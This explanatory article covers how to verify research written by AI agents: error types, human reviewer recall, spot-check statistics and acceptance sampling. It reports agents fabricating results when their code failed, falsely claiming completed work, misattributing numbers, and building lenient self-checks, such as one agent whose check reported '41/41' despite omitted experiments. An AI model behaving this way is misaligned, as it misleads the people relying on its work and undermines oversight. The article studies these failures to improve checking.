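# Verifying research produced by AI agents: sampling, automated checks, second-agent review and exhaustive review

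## The errors in agent-written research and the ways to check for them

A research agent is an AI model that carries out a research task over many steps, using tools such as web search, a code interpreter and a file system. People use these agents to review literature, analyse data, run computational experiments and write up the results. An *output* is a finished piece of this work that someone will use, such as a report, an analysis or a paper. Verifying an output means establishing that its statements agree with the sources, data and experiments behind them. Verification methods range from a person reading every line to software that looks up each reference, and they differ in which errors they catch and how many hours they take.

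Most research agents work through a similar sequence, which *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) divides into planning, execution and writing. The agent splits the goal into smaller tasks, searches for sources, writes and debugs code, and then writes up what it has gathered. Some systems add a reviewer agent that criticises the draft. Mistakes in one stage can affect the stages after it. If the agent misreads the question while planning, it will answer the wrong question, even if its code is careful and its prose is fluent.

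A literature report may consist of text and references only, but an agent that runs experiments can also hand over its code, its result files and its logs (the running record of what each program did). These extra files can make checking much more accurate. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* (2026) summarises an experiment by Luo and colleagues on hidden methodological failures in agent-written research. Audits of the manuscript alone were right 53.7% of the time, barely better than guessing on a balanced set of cases. With the workflow files, accuracy rose to 81.5%.

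### Output and reading time

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 report on the company's own research staff, estimates that the share of tasks agents completed unaided rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for work of four to eight hours. The success rate depended heavily on the type of task. It was 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

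Each researcher ran the equivalent of 5.7 agent workdays per calendar day, eleven times the figure for May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026), which covers the same report. At eight hours per workday, that is about 46 hours of agent work. A researcher who spent the whole workday checking it would have about ten minutes for each of those hours. Not all of it needs reading, since an agent that watches a training run overnight may have only a line to report.

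More than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks did not succeed without help, and reviewers cannot always tell which ones from the finished files. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work that looks complete can contain mistakes that take substantial human correction. OpenAI warned that part of the improvement in the success rate may reflect changes in what researchers choose to delegate. Steering agents also takes time. OpenAI's first *Research acceleration* report (September 2026) found that humans intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks of the previous six months.

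Reading is also the easy part of checking. Rasheed and colleagues argue that an agent can write a scientific report in minutes, while the reader's main work is tracing which passage supports which sentence. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents six days to answer the main questions of two unpublished papers. The original authors rejected both of the resulting papers, and the research team then spent over a hundred hours on the agents' logs. The team was also studying how the agents behaved, so fifty hours a paper isn't an estimate for routine checking, but it indicates how much material can lie behind one manuscript. Readers also can't rely on questioning the author. Peer review developed around human contributors whom others could question and sanction, and *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, a position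 paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, argues that agents break that assumption.

### Four kinds of claim

A *claim* is a single checkable statement in an output. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) extracted 14,577 numerical claims from 99 agent-written papers, about 147 per paper. Checking a claim requires tracing it to something outside the text, and what that is depends on whether the claim is a citation, a number, a description of method or a conclusion.

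A citation must lead to a real document containing a passage that supports the citing sentence under the same conditions. Rasheed and colleagues describe how ChemCrow, a chemistry agent, planned correct syntheses but credited the reaction conditions to papers on different catalysts or starting materials. Checking only that the references exist would not have caught these errors.

A checker should trace each number to its entry in a result file from the run that the sentence describes. One paper that Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined reported a fidelity of 0.9992 for the proposed method. That value was in the agent's files, but it belonged to the baseline, the older method that the new one was supposed to beat.

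The method described in a paper has to match the code and the logs. Typical mismatches in the same study were 400 training epochs (passes through the training data) in the paper but 320 in the logs, and ten random seeds in the paper but nine actual runs. Some mismatches are much larger. *ScientistOne* (2026) reports a method section that described a different algorithm from the one in the code.

A conclusion is harder to trace, because it has to be checked against all the relevant experiments, including the unfavourable ones. In one project by The AI Scientist, an early automated research system from Sakana AI, the goal was to reduce the computation needed for training while keeping accuracy. The experiments raised accuracy but used more computation. The manuscript still presented the result as improved training efficiency, with accuracy as the main evidence, a kind of error that could occur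 even if every number in the paper were correct.

A claim's *provenance* is the recorded link to the source, file or run that produced it. Without that link, a checker cannot tell whether the claim is true or false. In *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish unverifiable claims from false ones. On one task, they examined 16 claims by the research system InternAgent-1.5 that the code matched the described design. They found no confirmed mismatches, but all 16 claims were unverifiable. For their own system, which keeps provenance records by design, they could confirm 47 of 49 claims. The ranking deserves some caution because they built one of the systems compared, but poor record-keeping can clearly make claims impossible to check.

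### How often agent-written papers fail

An error is *material* if the person who asked for the work would send it back because of that error. The *error rate* is the share of outputs that contain a material error before any checking. No study measures exactly this rate. The nearest evidence, from tests of whole papers, is not encouraging.

Beel and colleagues evaluated The AI Scientist in 2025 and found wrong or invented numbers in four of seven manuscripts. *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) assembled 201 research tasks from machine-learning workshops and tested Claude Code, a coding agent, on the experimental stage of ten of them. In about 80% of cases the results were fabricated or invalid. Repeatedly, the code failed to run and the agent made up results instead. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026) also examines pressure to finish, and 34.2% of its 231 runs ended in failure or a flawed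 output. Its tasks were built as integrity dilemmas, so this figure should not be read as a rate for ordinary work.

The most detailed recent evidence comes from *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Ten scientists, most of them with ties to US Department of Energy laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to papers in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science, and set out the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. Nine agents each attempted all 15 problems, producing 135 submissions. Each agent had the original paper with its code and data, a task description that stated all the conditions, and internet access. There was no time limit, and each submission had to include a paper, the code and the logs.

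An AI judge, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, graded each submission four times against three sets of criteria: integrity (whether the paper matches the recorded work), completeness, and whether the result met the scientist's standard. None of the 135 submissions passed all three, and only 21, from three agents, passed on integrity.

| Agent | Papers passing the integrity gate, of 15 | Integrity criteria passed |
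|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 97.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 88.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 66.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 64.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 59.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 57.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 54.4% |

A paper fails if it misses a single criterion, and some of those failures would not lead a reasonable client to send the work back. Lowering the pass mark to 90% of the criteria raises the number of passing papers from 21 to 31, but adds none for the bottom six agents, so the strict rule explains little of their result. The most common failings were a mismatch between paper and code (90 submissions), numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence (85) and false claims of completed work (68). Outright cheating was rare by comparison. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that 52% of the verdicts on agreement between paper and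 code were fails, compared with 1% of those on hard-coded values. Most of the unsupported numbers they labelled by hand were real values taken from the wrong place.

The scientists read a selection of the papers, and the judge agreed with them on all 41 of their points about whether a paper had met its goal. Agreement was 83% on the major weaknesses that the judge's criteria covered and 64% on scientific quality. These comparisons did not directly test the judge's integrity verdicts, and the judge is the same model as the best performer. Alfaqeeh and colleagues regraded 30 submissions with Claude Opus 5.5 as judge, which passed 12, compared with 6 for the official judge. Both judges ranked OpenAI's agents cleanest, so the order of the agents seems more reliable than any particular pass rate.

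*MLR-Bench* and *Into the Unknown* used different tasks and standards, so the 80% from the first and the 84% that failed in the second don't show that nothing improved. Within *Into the Unknown*, the newest models did far better than those a few months older, and OpenAI has since released a successor to the best of them. If a team relies on a published error rate, that rate is probably for a model the team no longer uses.

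The agents' own assurances are a poor substitute for checking their work. Lee and colleagues read the working records of 64 submissions and found lenient self-checking in 58. In one, Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments, left four of them out of its launch script, and then built its completion check from that same script. The check returned "41/41" despite the missing experiments, and the agent kept relying on it in later reviews.

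### Measuring how good a check is

Suppose, as an invented example, that a team has 100 outputs, 20 of which contain a material error, and runs a check that either flags each output as wrong or passes it.

| | Material error | No material error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked wrong | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Let through | 4 | 72 | 76 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

*Recall* is the share of errors that the check finds, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The 4 bad outputs it misses become *escaped errors* once someone uses them. The 8 sound outputs it marks as wrong are *false alarms*, and each takes a person time to clear. *Precision* is the share of a check's positive verdicts that are right, here 16 of 24 "wrong" verdicts, or 67%.

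Some checks certify items as sound instead of flagging errors, and their precision is the share of certified items that are sound. If letting an item through counted as certifying it, the precision of those certificates would be 72 of 76, or 95%. But many certifying tools give no result for items they cannot confirm, so a missing certificate does not mean the tool found the item wrong.

These figures depend on how many of the outputs are wrong to begin with. If 80 of 100 outputs are wrong, which is close to the overall failure rate in *Into the Unknown*, the same check, with 80% recall and a false alarm for one sound output in ten, finds 64 errors and raises only 2 false alarms. The precision of its "wrong" verdicts rises to 97%, but 16 of the 34 outputs it passes, nearly half, are wrong.

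The table counts whole outputs, but many tools check single claims, and a tool that finds most bad citations may still pass a paper whose conclusion is wrong. Faults also vary in severity, so a recall figure that counts them all equally can look good because a check catches the trivial ones. In *FARS* (2026), a project on fully automated research, human reviewers compared agent-written papers with their code, logs and raw results. They treated 16 of 21 mentions of fabricated results as integrity violations, but only 4 of 31 mentions of faults in language or reasoning.

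### Methods of checking

In exhaustive review, a person checks every claim in every output. In a spot-check, a person reviews only a sample. Automated reference checks look up each citation to see whether the work exists and, in some versions, whether it supports the sentence. Other software checks whether reported statistics are consistent with one another or whether numbers match the agent's result files. Rerunning the code shows whether it reproduces the reported results. A proof checker can test each step of a mathematical argument written in a formal language. In a second-agent check, another agent session reviews the output, using the same model or a different one. The team sets a release rule in advance to determine which outputs people may use without human review.

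Any of these methods can be used to find errors for correction or to measure how common they are, and a method that is good at one may be bad at the other. If a reader who misses nothing checks 20 of the 100 outputs in the table at random, the reader will on average find 4 of the 20 bad ones and leave 16 in circulation. That is a poor way to find errors, but 4 in 20 is also an estimate of the error rate among the 80 unread outputs, which a team needs in order to decide whether it can keep leaving them unread. The check in the table finds 16 bad outputs, four times as many, but the 24 outputs it marks don't give the error rate, because they include 8 false alarms and leave out 4 bad outputs. To estimate the number of false alarms and misses, a person would have to read some of the outputs the check marked and some of those it did not.

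## What exhaustive human review catches and costs

Human reviewers miss errors, sometimes most of them, even when they check everything. In the spot-check example, the reader missed nothing, which kept the arithmetic simple. Researchers can measure the recall of exhaustive review by planting known errors in a document, giving it to reviewers who don't know where the errors are, and counting how many they report.

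### Planted errors

Medical journals ran the best-known experiments of this kind. Godlee and colleagues (1998) took a paper that a general medical journal had already accepted, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two, or 25%. The trial tested whether reviewers do better when they don't know who wrote the paper or when they have to sign their reports, and neither made a significant difference. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that about 16% of the reviewers found none of the weaknesses. It also summarises a similar trial in which 203 reviewers found about a third of ten major errors, and 68% of them did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions.

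Training reviewers helps very little. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues randomly assigned 607 BMJ reviewers to a face-to-face course, a self-taught package or no training. Each reviewer received three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors planted in it. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, before any training, and 2.71 and 3.0 in the next two, or 29% to 33% of the major errors. The differences between the groups were small.

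These figures probably understate what a claim-by-claim check would find. Journal reviewers advise an editor on whether to publish, and one serious flaw is enough to recommend rejection, so they have little need to list the rest. But that doesn't explain the reviewers who let the papers through, who tended to find fewer errors. In the BMJ trial, over 60% of reviewers who recommended rejection had spotted the most commonly found error, a biased method of assigning patients to treatments, compared with fewer than 40% of the other reviewers.

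Reviewers in the BMJ trial spent an average of 109 minutes per paper without training and 117 with it, according to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*. At 109 minutes for 2.58 major errors, finding each one took about 42 minutes of expert time. Exhaustive review would take longer. The agent-written papers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined contained about 147 numerical claims each, so checking the numbers alone would take nearly five hours per paper at two minutes per claim.

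Recall is much higher for short documents in a fixed format. In a 2024 experiment by Gertz and colleagues, radiologists checked 200 radiology reports, half of which contained planted errors such as a left-right mix-up or a missing word. Senior radiologists found 89.3% of the 150 errors and less senior radiologists found 80.0%, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *GPT-4 Matches Radiologists in Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports*. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* gives the fastest reader's time as 25 seconds per report, at a cost of $0.42.

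Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones. *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using errors that radiologists had made in ordinary work. Eight people, two from each of four groups, read 100 reports containing 120 such errors and 100 reports without any.

| Readers | Errors found | False alarms |
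|---|---|---|
| Senior radiologists | 78% | 0% |
| Junior radiologists | 80% | 1% |
| Doctors in other specialties | 66% | 13% |
| People without medical training | 38% | 17% |

Seniority made no difference, but knowledge of the subject mattered a great deal. The readers without medical training missed most of the errors and also raised the most false alarms, which someone else would have had to clear. Both radiology experiments somewhat overstate how well human review works. Zhou and colleagues left out errors that a reader could confirm only by going back to the scan, so every remaining error was visible in the text. In agent-written research, a reader can find many errors, such as a real value copied from the wrong run, only by opening the result files.

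A second reviewer can find errors that the first one missed. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had 45 scientists assess reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. It reports that one human reviewer raised only 25.8% of the points that another had raised. If two reviewers each found 30% of the errors independently, together they would find 51%, and three would find 66%. The gain is likely to be smaller because some errors are hard for everyone to find, and each extra reviewer has to do another full review. For comparison, the best AI system tested in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) caught 71 of 100 errors planted in psychology papers.

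### Rare errors

People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked volunteers to look for tools among pictures of other objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only one display in a hundred did.

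The effect can be much larger. Players of a mobile game about screening airport luggage spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

The usual explanation, described by Cox (2026) in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, is that observers who rarely find anything start to demand stronger evidence before they report a target and give up sooner on each display. This also reduces false alarms, so a reviewer who flags very little may seem precise while missing a lot. Haste is part of the problem, as observers catch many of their own misses when they get a chance to correct their last answer.

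These experiments used pictures, and the effect may be weaker or stronger for someone reading a report. But the conditions are similar. If 3 of a paper's 147 numbers are wrong, the reader meets one bad number for every 48 good ones. As agents improve, bad numbers become rarer still, and readers will probably miss a larger share of them. A better agent is still worth having because fewer errors get through. At the miss rates Wolfe and colleagues measured, reviewers would miss 35 errors if 500 of 1,000 items were wrong, and 3 if 10 were wrong. Recall would fall from 93% to 70%, though, and a team that had measured its reviewers on an older, worse agent would not know. It could measure the drop by inserting a few known errors into the work and counting how many the reviewers catch.

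### Trust in competent-looking work

Over-reliance means accepting an automated system's output when it is wrong, often because it looks competent. Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested this in an experiment with 758 management consultants. The researchers chose one task that looked like ordinary consulting work but that the AI model handled badly. On that task, consultants with access to the model finished faster than those without it but were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer.

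The participants may have checked very little because they trusted the model too much. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, an analysis of how to measure the time that AI saves, offers another explanation. A mistake in an experiment has few consequences for the participant, so even someone who knew exactly how unreliable the model was might have checked very little. The published data can't separate the two explanations. The result is the same for a team that relies on reviewers, but the remedy differs. Telling reviewers the true error rate would help if they trust the model too much, but would do little if they have little at stake.

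*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) collects shortcuts that other researchers have seen people take. Readers treat fluent prose or the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. Developers assume that an agent will follow its stated plan and that code is correct if it passes its tests. People who have to approve one step after another stop paying attention to what they approve. Most of these shortcuts work well with human colleagues, whose careful presentation usually reflects careful work, but an agent can produce the same presentation with almost no effort.

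*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether presenting an agent's work better helps reviewers, in three studies with twelve employees of a large technology company in each. The agent, Magentic-UI, operates a web browser and shows the user its plan, its actions and a series of screenshots.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could step in at any time. Adding a pizza to a shopping cart went wrong in 1 of 9 completed attempts, collecting a website's tuna recipes in 5 of 10, and working out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes in 10 of 12. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Three participants noticed this, but none of them got the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent was not on the official website but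 decided to trust it anyway.

The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished task: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to the evidence, and a checklist of requirements with a list of the agent's assumptions. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong outputs with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. The ranking is tentative because each design was tested on different tasks. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process seemed reasonable, which may be why the flowchart, which focused most on process, did worst.

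For the third study, the researchers built an interface around the checklist, with links from each item to the relevant part of the agent's record, and compared it with the ordinary display. Twelve new participants judged four outputs with each interface, two right and two wrong, with about five minutes for each output. They judged 35 of 48 outputs correctly (73%) with the ordinary display and 37 (77%) with the new one. The paper's averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong outputs with either interface, so they caught no more errors with the new design. The two extra correct judgements came from rejecting fewer sound outputs.

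Participants caught errors faster with the new interface, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But when they accepted a wrong output, they were more confident in the decision, rating their confidence 4.8 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.6. This increase in confidence was the only effect whose 95% confidence interval excluded zero, and it did so narrowly. With twelve participants, the study could easily have missed a modest gain in accuracy. The green ticks on the checklist may have contributed to the confidence, because participants saw a tick even when the agent had wrongly recorded a requirement as met.

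Participants missed nearly half of the wrong outputs, even though the conditions should have helped them. Half of the outputs were wrong, and the participants' only job was to judge whether each answer was correct.

### Invented citations at NeurIPS

Reviewers also miss errors that anyone could confirm in a minute. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, assigns at least three reviewers to every submission. GPTZero, which makes AI-detection software, checked the references in 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted for the 2025 conference. It found at least 100 invented citations in 51 papers, according to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*. One paper credited a source to "John Doe and Jane Smith", and another cited a preprint whose identifier had the letter X in place of its last digits.

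GPTZero was promoting a citation checker at the time, but its examples are easy to verify. The company checked only accepted papers, and nobody knows how many papers with invented references the reviewers rejected, so its count does not give their recall. The affected papers were only about 1% of those checked. The reviewers probably never looked up the references, since reviewers with many submissions to read mostly spend their time on the argument and the experiments. A fourth reviewer reading the same way would not have helped much, but someone assigned to look up every reference would have found most of the invented ones.

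More substantial mistakes also get published. For *To Err Is Human* (2025), researchers checked possible mistakes that an AI tool had flagged in 60 published AI papers. They confirmed 263 and judged 86 of them substantive, an average of more than one per paper.

### The limit that review puts on speed

Suppose a task takes a person *H* minutes unaided. With an agent, the person spends *P* minutes specifying the task, *L* minutes waiting and *V* minutes reviewing the result. Any repairs come on top of that, so the total is at least *P* + *L* + *V*. The speedup is the unaided time divided by the total, and therefore

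speedup ≤ *H* / (*P* + *L* + *V*).

Lijo calls this a version of Amdahl's law, the rule in computing that the part of a job that cannot go faster limits the speedup of the whole. A faster agent shortens *L* and a more accurate one needs fewer repairs, but the speedup cannot exceed *H*/*V* as long as review takes *V* minutes. If the person can do other work while the agent runs, *L* no longer counts toward the hours they spend, but the result arrives no sooner.

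The best-known figures come from GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks that OpenAI published in 2025. Experts needed an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt, so reviewing was about 3.7 times as fast. Adding about three minutes of waiting for the model would lower that to 3.6, the upper limit Lijo gives for GPT-5.

GPT-5 fell far short of the ceiling because experts had to redo the outputs that failed. The GDPval paper reports a speedup of 1.12 to 1.39 after review and rework. A simple example shows how rework can use up most of the time saved. If experts spend 112 minutes reviewing each output and redo 60% of them from scratch at 404 minutes each, the average task takes 112 + 0.6 × 404, or about 354 minutes, a speedup of 1.14. If they redo only 10%, the average is about 152 minutes and the speedup is 2.7. OpenAI said when it announced the benchmark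 that models could complete the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts, but that figure excludes review and rework.

The models in GDPval's 2025 results are now well out of date. Newer models fail less often, which moves the speedup closer to the ceiling, but the ceiling rises only if people review faster. The amount of output to review has also grown. Each OpenAI researcher ran 46 hours of agent work per day, which would take more than 12 hours to check at GDPval's ratio of review time to expert time, although an hour of agent work is not really equivalent to an hour of expert work.

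People can always finish faster by reviewing less. Lijo imagines two analysts who receive the same AI draft of a brief that would take ninety minutes to write by hand. One checks it against the companies' filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it, likes it and hands it over after six minutes. Measured by time alone, the speedups are 2.6 and 15, but the second analyst has passed on two errors. How much checking is worthwhile depends on how serious such errors would be.

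### When full review is worth the hours

Full review makes sense when it takes much less time than production. If an analysis would take a person three weeks (120 hours) and a specialist can check it properly in four hours, the work can still go up to 30 times faster with full review, so review hardly limits the time saved. GDPval's tasks were less favourable because reviewing one took more than a quarter of the time needed to do it. The ratio of production time to review time varies widely between kinds of work, and a team can measure its own by timing a few reviews.

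Exhaustive review also makes sense when there are few outputs. A group that produces two papers a month has time to spend a day checking each, and would save little time by designing a sampling scheme. Exhaustive review also suits the first outputs from a new agent or a new kind of task, when the team doesn't yet know the error rate.

Some outputs need a full reading because only the person who asked for the work can tell whether it is right. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that participants often changed their minds about what they wanted once they saw a result. Those who noticed that an aquarium's prices varied by day disagreed about which price to use. An automated check can't decide that unless someone has written the preference down.

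When one missed error could harm a patient or sink a large investment, a few more hours of review are worthwhile, which is the usual argument for having a person read everything. A single reading that finds a third of the major errors is still weak protection, so the way the team reviews matters most in these cases. The reviewer should know the subject, since non-specialists fell far behind specialists in the radiology experiment. They should also have the code, logs and result files, which made audits much more accurate in the experiment by Luo and colleagues. A checklist of specific items may also help. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, junior researchers with some training and a checklist were better at spotting inadequate reporting of clinical trials than the journals' usual reviewers.

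## What random spot-checks can show

A reviewer who checks 50 of 1,000 outputs can learn about the other 950 only if the 50 were chosen at random. The US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), a standard for inspecting batches of goods, defines a sample as units drawn at random "without regard to their quality". A reviewer who picks outputs that look odd may well find more errors, but the results won't show how common errors are in the rest. The simplest safeguard is to pick the sample with a random number generator after the outputs are finished.

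The arithmetic below assumes at first that the reader catches every material error in the outputs they read.

### A clean sample

If a share *p* of an agent's outputs contain a material error, the chance that *n* randomly chosen outputs are all sound is (1 − *p*)^*n*. At an error rate of 10%, a reader who checks 20 outputs has a 12% chance of finding nothing wrong, so a clean sample does not rule out that rate. At an error rate of 20%, the chance falls to about 1%, so a clean sample is strong evidence against a rate that high.

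The usual cut-off is 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound after *n* clean checks:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If 20 randomly chosen items are checked and none contains an error, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is 14%. If the true rate were higher, a random sample of 20 would be error-free less than one time in twenty.

A good approximation is 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. At *n* = 20 it gives 15%, close to the exact figure, but at *n* = 5 it gives 60% where the exact bound is 45%, so small samples need the full formula. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, quoting a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. They applied it to published series of keyhole operations, none of which reported a blood-vessel injury that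 led to death or the loss of a limb. The true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 for a large series or 12 in 100 for a small one.

Five clean checks can't exclude an error rate of 45%, but a team that planned around that upper bound would probably waste a lot of time. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) warns that conservative bounds may backfire when people use them in later decisions, and recommends combining the sample with what is already known. If a team's earlier records amount to one bad output in 20 checks, five more clean checks bring the estimate to one in 25, or 4%. That is a more useful planning figure than 45%, provided the records come from the same agent doing the same kind of work. If they come from an older model, the estimate may be too high or too low.

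### When the sample contains errors

The same reasoning gives a bound when the reader finds *d* errors instead of none. The bound is the error rate at which the chance of finding *d* or fewer errors in *n* checks is exactly 5%:

Σ (from *i* = 0 to *d*) C(*n*, *i*) *p*^*i* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *i*) = 0.05

Here C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* outputs from *n*. The equation has no simple general solution, but spreadsheets can solve it, for example with BETA.INV(0.95, *d*+1, *n*−*d*) in Excel.

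| Errors found | Upper bound, 20 checks | Upper bound, 100 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14% | 3.0% |
| 1 | 22% | 4.7% |
| 2 | 28% | 6.2% |
| 5 | 46% | 10.2% |

Finding one error in 20 outputs and finding five in 100 both give an error rate of 5%, but the first result is compatible with a true rate as high as 22%, and the second with only about half that. In the example that introduced spot-checks, 4 of 20 outputs were bad, which gives an estimated error rate of 20% and an upper bound of 40%.

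Many people instead use a textbook shortcut, the estimate plus or minus about two standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of large samples follow a bell curve, and it fails badly when errors are rare. If the reader finds no errors, the interval runs from 0% to 0%, which would mean the agent never makes any. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) examined such intervals for small tests of AI models and found that, with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends Wilson intervals, a corrected version of the shortcut, or Bayesian ones. The exact binomial bound used here is instead often a little wider than necessary.

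### Why a fixed percentage is a poor rule

The strength of the evidence from a random spot-check depends on how many outputs someone reads and hardly at all on what share of the batch they make up. A rule like "check 5% of everything" is easy to remember, but it fixes the share rather than the number.

| Outputs in the batch | Outputs checked (5%) | Upper bound if all are sound |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 45% |
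| 1,000 | 50 | 5.8% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 0.6% |

The rule gives almost no information about the small batch and may give more than the team needs about the large one. It makes more sense to choose the error rate to rule out, then calculate how many checks that requires. Ruling out an error rate of 5% or more takes 59 clean checks in a batch of 10,000 and 45 in a batch of 100. The smaller batch requires fewer because checking 45 outputs leaves only 55 in which errors could remain.

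A spot-check also removes very few errors. Suppose 10 of 1,000 outputs are bad and a reader checks 50. The reader has about a 40% chance of finding at least one bad output. On average, the reader finds half of one, and correcting it lowers the error rate from 1% to 0.95%. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the reader would have to check about 258 outputs, and would still miss most of the ten.

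### Acceptance sampling

Acceptance sampling is a formal procedure that manufacturers use to decide what to do with items nobody inspected. Harold Dodge and Harry Romig developed it in the 1920s, and the US military used it to test bullets in the Second World War. *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, part of a statistics handbook from the US standards institute NIST, points out that testing every bullet would have left none to fire. Reading a report doesn't destroy it, but NIST also recommends the method when full inspection costs too much or takes too long.

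The inspector groups items into batches and draws *n* items at random from each. If the sample contains no more than *c* bad items, where *c* is the acceptance number, the inspector accepts the whole batch. Otherwise, the inspector rejects it. In rectifying inspection, someone then examines every item in the rejected batch and replaces the bad ones.

Plotting the chance of acceptance against the true error rate gives the plan's operating characteristic curve. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* works through a plan with *n* = 52 and *c* = 3 for batches of 10,000:

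| True error rate | Chance of acceptance | Average error rate after inspection | Average items inspected per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.8% | 1.0% | 70 |
| 3% | 93% | 2.8% | 753 |
| 6% | 62% | 3.7% | 3,836 |
| 10% | 22% | 2.2% | 7,779 |
| 12% | 11.5% | 1.4% | 8,854 |

As the true error rate increases, the average error rate after inspection rises and then falls. Good batches pass and had few errors to begin with, while very bad batches nearly always fail, and the full inspection then removes their errors. The average after inspection peaks at 3.7%, when the true rate is about 6%. This limit applies to the average over many batches, but a batch with a 10% error rate that happens to pass still has nearly all of its errors.

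To design a plan, a team picks a low error rate at which it wants to accept nearly every batch and a higher one at which it wants to reject nearly every batch. Those two points on the curve determine *n* and *c*. With 52 checks, setting *c* to zero would reject 41% of batches whose error rate is only 1%, and the team would then have to read those batches in full.

For research outputs, the main obstacle is the time that full inspection takes. The BMJ's reviewers took 109 minutes per paper. At that pace, reading the remaining 9,948 papers of a rejected batch would take about 18,000 hours. A team could use batches of one or two hundred, but then 52 checks would be a large part of the total work. It could instead send a rejected batch back to the agent for revision and draw a new sample. This takes much less time, but a bad batch resubmitted often enough will eventually pass by luck.

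Standards for acceptance sampling also contain rules for changing how strict the inspection is. The 1989 edition from the Department of Defense sets them out as follows:

| Change | Condition |
|---|---|
| Normal to tightened | 2 out of 5 or fewer consecutive batches fail |
| Tightened to normal | 5 consecutive batches pass |
| Normal to reduced | 10 consecutive batches pass with few bad items in the samples, and production is steady |
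| Reduced to normal | 1 batch fails, or production becomes irregular |
| Stop sampling | 5 batches fail under tightened inspection |

Tightened inspection usually keeps the same sample size but lowers the acceptance number, while reduced inspection uses smaller samples. The counts that trigger tightening exclude resubmitted batches, so a producer can't improve its record by resubmitting rejected ones. Once the last rule applies, inspectors can't resume sampling until someone has corrected the cause.

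The current international standard, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), usually cited as ISO 2859-1, keeps the switching system and adds a procedure for skipping inspection of some batches from producers who qualify. ISO says switching protects the customer when quality drops and gives the producer an incentive, since consistently good work leads to cheaper inspection. The protection carries over to AI agents fairly well, but the incentive carries over only to the people who maintain the agent, since closer inspection won't by itself make the agent more careful.

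Both standards depend on stable production. ISO's rules are for a series of batches from one producer using one process, and users must treat different producers or processes separately. A new model version is surely a different process, and a rewritten prompt or an unfamiliar type of task may be one too. Under a strict reading, the team would therefore return to normal inspection after every model update. With the 52-item plan, the team must read 520 items across ten passing batches before it can inspect less, and many teams will have changed models by then.

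### Claims from the same paper

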